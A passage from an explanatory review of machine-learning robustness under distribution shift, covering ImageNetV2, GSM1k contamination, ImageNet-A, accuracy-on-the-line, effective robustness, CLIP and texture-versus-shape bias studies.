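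They then estimated how models would do on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Reweighting the photographs by the new votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give a noisy estimate of selection frequency, and using a statistical model of the remaining noise cut the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, which is about 30% of the original. Some of the remaining drop may come from further bias, for instance because some workers select more freely than others, and some may come from overfitting.

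The correction also weakens the earlier claim that better ImageNet models lose less accuracy on the new test set than worse ones. Each point gained on the old set now corresponds to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, down from 1.1. But better models don't lose more accuracy either, so there is still no sign that progress on ImageNet was illusory.

### Whether people find the new photographs harder

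If the photographs in ImageNetV2 are less clear, we might expect people to do worse on it too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, with five of the paper's own authors as labellers. The five trained for weeks on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including its 118 breeds of dog, and wrote a labelling guide. Each then labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in random order.

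The usual way of scoring would have been unfair to both people and models. A photograph of a desk often also shows a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet categories, but only one of them counts as correct. Shankar and colleagues therefore reviewed every answer and accepted any label that was true of the photograph. They also reported results for photographs that people typically labelled within a minute, about three quarters of the total. The two people in this table had never seen the test photographs before:

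| | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, quick | ImageNetV2, quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| Best model (trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Person E | 97.2% | 96.5% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

On ImageNetV2, all five people scored within a percentage point of their ImageNet accuracy, while models lost 5 to 8 points. Models still lost accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 when tested only on the photographs that people found easy.

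This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ImageNetV2 is simply a more difficult test. The two findings could both hold if selection frequency measures how readily a worker skimming a grid picks out a photograph. That worker may pass over an object that is small or seen from an odd angle, while someone who spends half a minute on the photograph can still recognize it. On this reading, Engstrom and colleagues identified what differs between the two sets, and Shankar and colleagues showed that trained people can cope with the difference but networks can't. However, the study tested only five people, who were hardly typical, and with 1,000 photographs per set it could have missed a drop in human accuracy of one or two percentage points.

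*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial portion of the models' drop to photographs with several valid labels, which are more common in ImageNetV2. Consistent with this, Shankar and colleagues found smaller drops when they accepted every valid label. Those drops were still 5 to 8 points, so single-label scoring explains only part of the decline.

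The models in the comparison are also from 2020 or earlier. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports later models scoring above 97% on ImageNet when any valid label counts, about as well as the best person in that comparison. When experts reviewed the answers still marked wrong, they found that nearly half were correct. These results are for the original ImageNet, so they don't show whether the gap on ImageNetV2 has closed.

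### The same design for language models

A language model trains on text from the web, which may include questions that researchers later test it on. This is called contamination, and it inflates the model's score on the old test. It differs from distribution shift, in which the new test itself is different. Either one can make a model score lower on new questions than on old ones.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, set out to measure the inflation. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a popular set of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from language models, and called the new set GSM1k.

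The researchers put most of their effort into ruling out a shift. The writers matched the number of steps per problem, and the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. They then showed people four old problems and one new one, and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People picked it out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8k existed did about equally well on both tests, but models that old solve so few of these problems that a gap would be hard to see.

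Some models did up to 8 points worse on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at nearly every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, every model lost accuracy. Harder problems should have lowered the leading models' accuracy too, so the drops on GSM1k probably come from how particular models were trained.

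Contamination is only part of the reason. A model tends to give a high probability to text it has memorised. Models that gave GSM8k's text a higher probability did tend to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and one model with a large gap gave the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on problems resembling GSM8k, or picked the version of their model that scored best on it. Recht and colleagues had looked for overfitting from this kind of selection in image classifiers and had not found it.

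Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a gap does not mean that a model has only memorised answers.

These results cover models from mid-2024 and earlier. Zhang and colleagues kept the problems private but promised to publish them by June 2025, after which they can end up in training data, as GSM8k did. An alternative to collecting new problems is to write each question as a small program that produces new numbers every time. Zhang and colleagues object that this covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, because the wording and reasoning stay the same.

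### Photographs chosen because a network failed on them

ImageNetV2 was meant to be no harder than ImageNet, whereas Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, deliberately collected unaltered photographs that a network gets wrong. Their test set, ImageNet-A, covers 200 ImageNet categories, which they chose so that confusing two of them would be a serious mistake.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs from Flickr, the nature website iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each one. They deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right answer more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often any one confusion could appear, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx, and then picked clear photographs by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs,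 8,925 passed the networks' filter, 1,452 remained before the selection by hand, and 80 were kept. The full set has 7,500 photographs.

A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of them right, while ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal photographs of the same categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Networks not used in the filtering also did poorly. ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and the best vision transformer in the study scored 28.2%. The researchers saw signs of shortcuts in the failures, such as networks associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels.

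The augmentations that do best on corrupted images did little on ImageNet-A. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to only 3.8%, and CutMix, which had not helped against corruption, raised it to 7.3%. Adversarial training lowered it to 1.7%. Differences this small are weak evidence about any method, because the filter had already forced ResNet-50's accuracy close to zero. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images helped more, raising accuracy to 11.4%.

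These first scores are long out of date. CLIP, released in 2021, already classified most of ImageNet-A correctly.

### Why the accuracy curve has a kink

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet. Such plots are fairly straight for most new test sets, but the one for ImageNet-A stays almost flat near zero up to ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy and then climbs steeply.

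The filter produces this shape. Suppose photographs can be ranked from easiest to hardest, and each model gets everything right up to some point in the ranking. ResNet-50 gets 76% of them right, and the filter deletes all of those, leaving the hardest 24%. A model that got 70% of the original photographs right now scores zero, because the filter has removed all the ones it could recognise. A model that got 82% right still recognises 6 of every 24 that remain, or 25%, and one that got 88% right scores 50%. Improving accuracy on the original photographs therefore leaves the filtered score at zero until a model passes ResNet-50's 76%, after which each extra point adds about four points to the filtered score.

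Real models' mistakes aren't perfectly nested as in the example, so weaker models still get a few photographs right. But ResNet-50's fall from over 90% to 2% still reflects how thoroughly the researchers filtered the photographs, removing 89% of the dragonflies, rather than how often the network fails on photographs in general. Likewise, a modest overall improvement can raise a score from 2% to 25%. It is more informative that other networks, with different designs, fail on so many of the same photographs.

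### Renditions and controlled photographs

Other test sets are difficult because of what their pictures show, and the pictures are chosen without using a model. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings for all 1,000 categories. The instructions for building ImageNet told workers to avoid drawings and paintings, so these pictures are very different from the training images. A sketch of a dog has the outline but none of the colour or fur, which makes it a good test of whether a network relies on texture.

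ObjectNet consists of photographs taken specifically for testing. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that the organisers controlled the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. A network that recognises chairs partly because they stand upright in dining rooms cannot use those cues when a chair is lying on its side on a bed. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories. Only 113 of these categories are also in ImageNet, so an ImageNet model can be tested on just 18,574 of the photographs. The licence forbids tuning models on ObjectNet and requires anyone who posts one of its photographs online to keep the one-pixel red border, presumably so that others can recognise the photograph and exclude it from their training data.

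Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the original evaluation gave models the whole scene. ObjectNet photographs tend to show several objects, whereas ImageNet photographs often show one, so a model could correctly name an object in the photograph and still be marked wrong. When Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each photograph and ran the models on only the contents of the box, accuracy rose by about 10% but remained much lower than on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues also note Borji's concerns about the quality of some labels, and that a substantial drop remains after allowing for them. The original evaluation therefore exaggerated the gap, but the models were still worse at recognising ordinary objects in unusual positions and places.

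## Comparisons across many models: accuracy on the line and effective robustness

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, every model lost accuracy but their ranking barely changed, so a model's score on the original test set predicted its score on the new one well. Later studies tested whether this holds for other kinds of shift, using hundreds or thousands of models. If better ordinary accuracy usually brings better accuracy under shift, a method for making models robust deserves credit only for the accuracy under shift it adds beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy predicts.

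### A straight line through thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested each model on data like its training data and on data from a shifted distribution, then plotted accuracy on the shifted data against accuracy on the familiar data. For many shifts, the points fall close to a straight line once both axes are rescaled, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

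The rescaling, called the probit transform, replaces an accuracy a by Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point can halve the errors. Three of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested show the effect:

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Original, rescaled | New, rescaled |
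|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.14 | 1.70 |
| 110-layer ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 1.06 | 0.62 |

In percentage points the three drops look very different, but on the new scale each model loses a little under half a unit.

Miller and colleagues report how well a line fits as R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

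| Trained on | Tested on | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst-scoring world region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
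| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 moved it along the line but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours were on the same line as modern networks, with lower accuracy.

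The wildlife figures are much weaker than the rest, especially for models trained from scratch. A high R² is also easier to get when the models range from poor to excellent, so it doesn't guarantee a precise prediction for any single model. For shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, Miller and colleagues conjecture that the line predicts the accuracy of ERM models to within one percentage point.

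### A Gaussian model that produces the line

General theory does not require a linear relationship between the two accuracies. The standard bounds only limit how far apart they can be, given the distance between the distributions. Miller and colleagues therefore looked for a simple setting in which a linear relationship does appear.

They take two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x has d coordinates and equals yμ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. A linear classifier answers with the sign of θ · x. Along the direction θ, the inputs of each class form a bell curve whose centre is θ · μ/‖θ‖ away from the decision boundary, so the accuracy on the original distribution D satisfies

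Φ⁻¹(acc_D) = θ · μ / (σ‖θ‖)

The shift changes the mean from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and changes the noise from σ to γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives the accuracy on the shifted distribution D′:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/γσ) (θ · Δ/‖θ‖)

In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term shrinks like 1/√d. The remaining terms give a line with slope α/γ, the same for every linear classifier. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the shift lowers one classifier's accuracy from 97.7% to 91.9% (2 to 1.4 on the rescaled axis) and another's from 84.1% to 75.8% (1 to 0.7).

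The derivation assumes that Δ is independent of θ. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose Δ to point opposite to θ, which makes the last term −β/γσ however large d is. Two classifiers with equal ordinary accuracy can then have very different accuracy under attack. The linear relationship also fails for real attacks. ERM models have almost no accuracy under standard attacks, whatever their ordinary accuracy, while adversarially trained models have some.

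Pretraining can break the assumption in the other direction. If the pretraining data contain information about Δ, the model can end up above the line.

The Gaussian model is only a starting point for explaining real data. Its line has no constant term, whereas the line through the three CIFAR-10 models above has a slope near 1 and a constant of about −0.45. The theorem also covers only linear classifiers, though nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in simulations.

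### Shifts without a line

Gaussian noise gives one of the worst fits of any corruption in CIFAR-10-C, although fog fits almost perfectly. Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar values, so the images vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The theory suggests that the fit is poor because independent noise on every pixel swamps the directions with little variation. This does the most damage to classifiers that rely on those directions, and accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal which classifiers those are. When Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

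Camelyon17, the set of tumour images from several hospitals, is a more serious exception to the linear trend because its shift is natural. The test images come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

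A developer can't assume that the model with the highest accuracy on familiar data will also do best on other data. The assumption is more reasonable if accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data have followed a linear trend across several similar shifts. For data from a new hospital, the assumption could lead the developer to choose a model that does no better than chance.

### Effective and relative robustness

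Taori and colleagues use the line to measure robustness. They begin with two models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first only 5, but ranking by shifted accuracy still favours the second, largely because it was more accurate to begin with.

Their measure compares each model with what its standard accuracy predicts. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) now denote the shifted accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts at standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

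ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose, using invented baseline figures, that ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically get 70% on the shifted data, and those with 90% get 80%. A model with 80% standard accuracy that gets 75% on the shifted data then has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = +5 points. A model with 90% standard accuracy that gets 76% has an effective robustness of 76 − 80 = −4 points. A model exactly on the trend has an effective robustness of zero.

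A method can raise ρ just by making a model worse on ordinary data. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model f into f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A useful method must improve both effective robustness and accuracy under shift. Suppose a method starts from an ordinary model with 90% accuracy on the original test set and 80% under shift, and produces a model with 80% and 75%. It has gained 5 points of effective robustness but lost 5 points of accuracy under shift.

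Effective robustness depends on a reliable baseline, so it means little for a shift like Camelyon17, where ordinary models don't follow a trend. The baseline prediction is also purely statistical, so a model can be on the trend while relying on features that will fail under some other shift.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They fitted the baseline to 78 models with ordinary training, using a logit scale, which is similar to a probit scale. Another 86 models used some technique meant to make them robust, such as special augmentation or adversarial training.

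The line fitted ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00), and ObjectNet and one set of video frames well (0.95 each). It fitted a second set of video frames less well (0.83), probably because that set's categories match ImageNet's poorly. Most of the methods meant to add robustness left models on the line. Adversarially trained models were above it on one kind of test, which takes a model's worst answer over neighbouring video frames, but they were usually no more accurate on that test than ordinary models.

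Training on much more data was the main exception, and its benefits were small and uneven. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Models trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5 points. EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million images from Google's internal JFT dataset, reached 1.1 points, since its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same JFT dataset had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

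To test whether the amount of data alone matters, Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as 1/32 of the images in each ImageNet category, and separately on as few as 125 of the categories. Accuracy changed in both cases but effective robustness did not, so more of the same data moves a model along the line. Both experiments only shrank ImageNet, so they don't test the effect of a much larger dataset that includes new kinds of images.

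### Whether resistance to synthetic damage carries over

The testbed also showed that robustness to corrupted images only weakly predicts robustness to natural shift. Among models with non-standard training, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better, but training on those corruptions did not improve it much.

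Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute the conclusion that synthetic robustness has little to do with natural robustness. They introduce DeepAugment, an augmentation that passes each training image through a network built to reproduce or sharpen images, while randomly altering that network, for instance by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output shows the same object, but with strange colours and textures that rotation or added noise would not produce.

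They tested DeepAugment on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, and compared it with ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories:

| Model | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretrained on ten times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
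| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Combining the two augmentations cut the error on renditions by over 10 points while leaving the error on photographs almost unchanged, so better ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these.

The benefit did not extend to changes in geography. The same study trained networks to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. A ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 28.6% on pictures from an older camera, but 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error in France only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. French shopfronts have different architecture, and training on distorted textures does not prepare a network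 for that difference. On clothing photographs with changes in zoom, viewpoint and occlusion, no method helped more than its gain in ordinary accuracy would explain.

The two groups' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R, and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. Their low correlations are for ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs much like ImageNet's. Few models were far from the line on that dataset, so there was little natural robustness to predict. Augmentation seems to help under natural shifts that change texture or sharpness, as the augmentation does. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentations help most against corruptions they resemble. An average over 15 corruptions is therefore a poor measure of robustness to natural shifts in general, though it can be informative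 about blur.

### CLIP and the search for its advantage

In 2021, CLIP scored far above the ImageNet trend on sketches, renditions, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, where earlier models had gained little, even though it had not been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Its advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10.2, where Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the line, and below models trained on ImageNet that they used on CIFAR-10 pictures without further training.

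CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in its training images, training set size, use of captions and loss function. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, and found that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the diversity of its training images. Training with captions added little robustness when the images were the same.

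Diverse web images may simply include pictures like those in the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this possibility for a network pretrained on Instagram, whose error on renditions fell from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram is full of drawings and paintings, so renditions may not have been a shift for that network. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the same possibility for CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed web images that were more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own training images are, then trained CLIP on the rest. CLIP kept most of its advantage, so near-copies of the test pictures are not the main explanation. The remaining data still included other sketches and paintings, though, and a model may learn from these what sketches look like in general.

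Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on data for one task, can remove the advantage. Miller and colleagues describe concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost effective robustness. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) propose averaging each weight of the fine-tuned network with the corresponding weight of the original. The averaged network keeps most of the accuracy gained on the task and recovers much of the lost robustness.

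Comparing models at equal ImageNet accuracy favors CLIP. ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution accuracy for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one trained on web images, so a CLIP model and an ImageNet model with equal ImageNet accuracy are not equally accurate on their own training distributions. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) instead predicts accuracy under shift from several test sets that together cover the training distributions of all the models. CLIP-like models show less effective robustness under this baseline.

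This suggests that much of CLIP's advantage on sketches comes from a broader training distribution rather than a better way of handling unfamiliar data. Outsiders cannot construct this baseline when a developer keeps the training data secret.

### When better models do worse

A shortcut can raise a model's accuracy on familiar data and lower it elsewhere, so the two accuracies could in principle be inversely correlated across models. Early comparisons did not find this pattern, but Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that they examined too narrow a selection of models.

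They started from ten networks trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining gave slightly higher accuracy on the training hospitals and lower accuracy on the new one. They then trained groups of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a much wider range of accuracies and showed a rise as well as a clear decline. Accuracy on the new hospital first improves with accuracy on the training hospitals, then declines as the model fits those hospitals too closely.

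When Teney and colleagues kept only the models retrained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern gave way to a vertical streak of models with similar ordinary accuracy but very different accuracy in the new hospital, as an earlier study had reported. They also found falling patterns of varying strength on four of five other datasets, using standard training methods. The Camelyon17 result is limited because the normally trained models differed very little in accuracy on the old hospitals, and the wider range came from a training method chosen to produce unusual models. But developers often use ordinary accuracy to decide when to stop training, and on this dataset that would lead them to stop at the wrong time.

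A small calculation in the spirit of Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model shows how the size of the shift decides the pattern. Suppose a core feature equals y plus noise with standard deviation 1. A background feature has the same form in training, but its mean becomes 0.8y under a mild shift and −0.5y under a severe one. A classifier adds the core feature to w times the background feature:

| Weight w on background | Training distribution | Mild shift | Severe shift |
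|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 63.8% |

The same three classifiers appear in every column. The one that relies most on the background looks best under the mild shift and worst under the severe shift.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues use this point to criticise popular benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). Models that ignore a spurious feature score better on a benchmark only if the feature becomes misleading enough in the test data. Where accuracy is on the line, the feature may still help, in which case benchmark scores cannot distinguish a robust model from one that depends on the feature. For testing methods against spurious correlations, they recommend favouring benchmarks where accuracy is not on the line. The positive trend is still useful to a developer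 who expects only mild shifts.

*Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label errors can also produce a falling line. A model that fits its training data perfectly has to memorise any wrong labels, and it can do so using nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the true label. This barely lowers accuracy on familiar data, where those features vary little, but a shift that changes them can cause many errors. More data does not fix this, because a larger noisy dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise.

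### Subsets that reverse the line

Average accuracy can rise while performance on many individual images falls. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, plotted the chance of a correct answer on a single image as models improved overall, and found that for some images it falls. One photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football, and only the better models switch to "football". The researchers built CIFAR-10-Neg from 1,000 CINIC-10 images on which better models do worse. Accuracy on this set falls by nearly 20 points as CIFAR-10 accuracy rises by 20.

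Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such subsets on a much larger scale. Their method, OODSelect, works in three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models and record which ones classify each shifted image correctly.
2. Choose how many images to keep, and give every image an adjustable weight between 0 and 1.
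3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent until accuracy on the kept images has the lowest possible correlation with in-distribution accuracy.

The search uses 60% of the models, its settings are chosen using another 20%, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%. On 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.85, but on a selected 50,000 of them (70%) it was −0.83. For online comments that the models had to classify as toxic or not, the correlation was 0.98 on all 52,823 and −0.96 on a selected 25,000. In PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the test images.

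The search is unlikely to have produced this pattern purely by chance. If the selected images were just ones that the better models in the search happened to get wrong, the correlation should disappear in models that the search had not used. It persisted in those models, though more weakly when they came from different architecture families. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive trend.

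The size of a subset is more misleading, because a negative correlation on 70% of the X-rays doesn't mean that better models do worse on 70% of the patients. Suppose a weaker model gets 60 of 100 images right. A better model gets 66 right, including 12 that the weaker one missed, but misses 6 that the weaker one got right. Removing those 12 images leaves 88, of which the weaker model gets 60 right and the better one 54. The trend is now reversed on 88% of the test set, though the better model does worse on only 6 images. In OODSelect, the reversal must hold across many models, which is harder to arrange, but the arithmetic is the same.

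A reversal also need not be due to distribution shift. Kaplun and colleagues found images in ordinary test sets on which accuracy falls as models improve, and ambiguous or wrong labels explain some of them. If an X-ray has the wrong label in a two-way choice, a better model will be marked wrong on it more often. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their subsets are not merely difficult or mislabelled, because the most frequently misclassified images gave correlations near zero. But when nearly every model fails on an image, its correlation with anything has to be near zero, so this result is weak evidence against label errors. A better test would be to run the same search on in-distribution images. If equally large subsets turned up there, the reversals could not count as evidence about the shift.

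Some of the negative correlations may also depend on a few extreme models. For 60,000 images from one Camelyon17 hospital, the ordinary correlation is −0.62, but the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, is +0.28. The evidence for a negative correlation is much stronger for the X-rays, where the rank correlation is −0.87 on the 50,000 selected images. The X-ray subsets also differ from the full set in medically recognisable ways. In one subset, 68% of the X-rays had a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall.

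The preprint claims that accuracy on the line is "often" an artifact of averaging over different kinds of images, while the abstract in the conference proceedings claims only that it can be. The evidence supports the weaker claim. A hospital that treats many patients with a particular condition has good reason to test a model on those patients separately, even if the model with the best overall accuracy on the original distribution also has the best average accuracy under shift.

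## People and networks tested on the same images

Comparing many models shows how much a shift reduces accuracy but not which features the models use. Experiments with people can help identify those features. People recognise a cat in a pencil sketch or through fog, so if a network answers differently on the same pictures, its mistakes are a clue to what it relies on.

### The cue-conflict experiment

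Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by their shape or surface texture. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have failed because drawings were unfamiliar rather than because texture was missing. The researchers therefore made more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture indicate different objects.

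They did this with style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's internal responses match the layout of one photograph and the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified it as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 photographs of textures to make 1,280 images, of which 1,200 had conflicting shape and texture cues. The four networks in the study classified each original photograph correctly. The 16 categories were cat, dog, bear, bird, elephant, car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane, chair, clock, oven, knife, bottle and keyboard. Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise that limits further processing in the brain. They then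 had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) ran this test on a ResNet-50 in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network's answers matched the shape's category for 11.7% of images and the texture's category for 48.4%. The other 40% matched neither and were not counted, so its shape bias was 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%.

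In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Another group of people, told to ignore shape and report texture, still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues then made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture can learn to use shape, though ordinary ImageNet requires little use of it. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the stylized ones.

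### Training data and architecture

Hermann and colleagues found that less artificial changes to the training data also work. In standard training, the network gets a random crop of each photograph, which can be as small as 8% of the picture and often cuts off the object's outline. They used larger crops and added simple augmentations one after another. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

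| Training of a ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Augmentations applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

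Architecture mattered less. Four networks trained with the same random crops had shape biases between 11.2% and 28.2%. Changing the training objective or replacing convolution with attention also had only a small effect.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite studies in which vision transformers and image-text models classified images by shape more often than convolutional networks did. These models usually also differ from older networks in their training data and augmentation, so attention, or the architecture more generally, may not be the reason.

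### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues doubt that the cue-conflict experiment measures texture bias at all, and they make three objections:

- The transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of shape, such as contours, so an answer that matches it need not come from texture.
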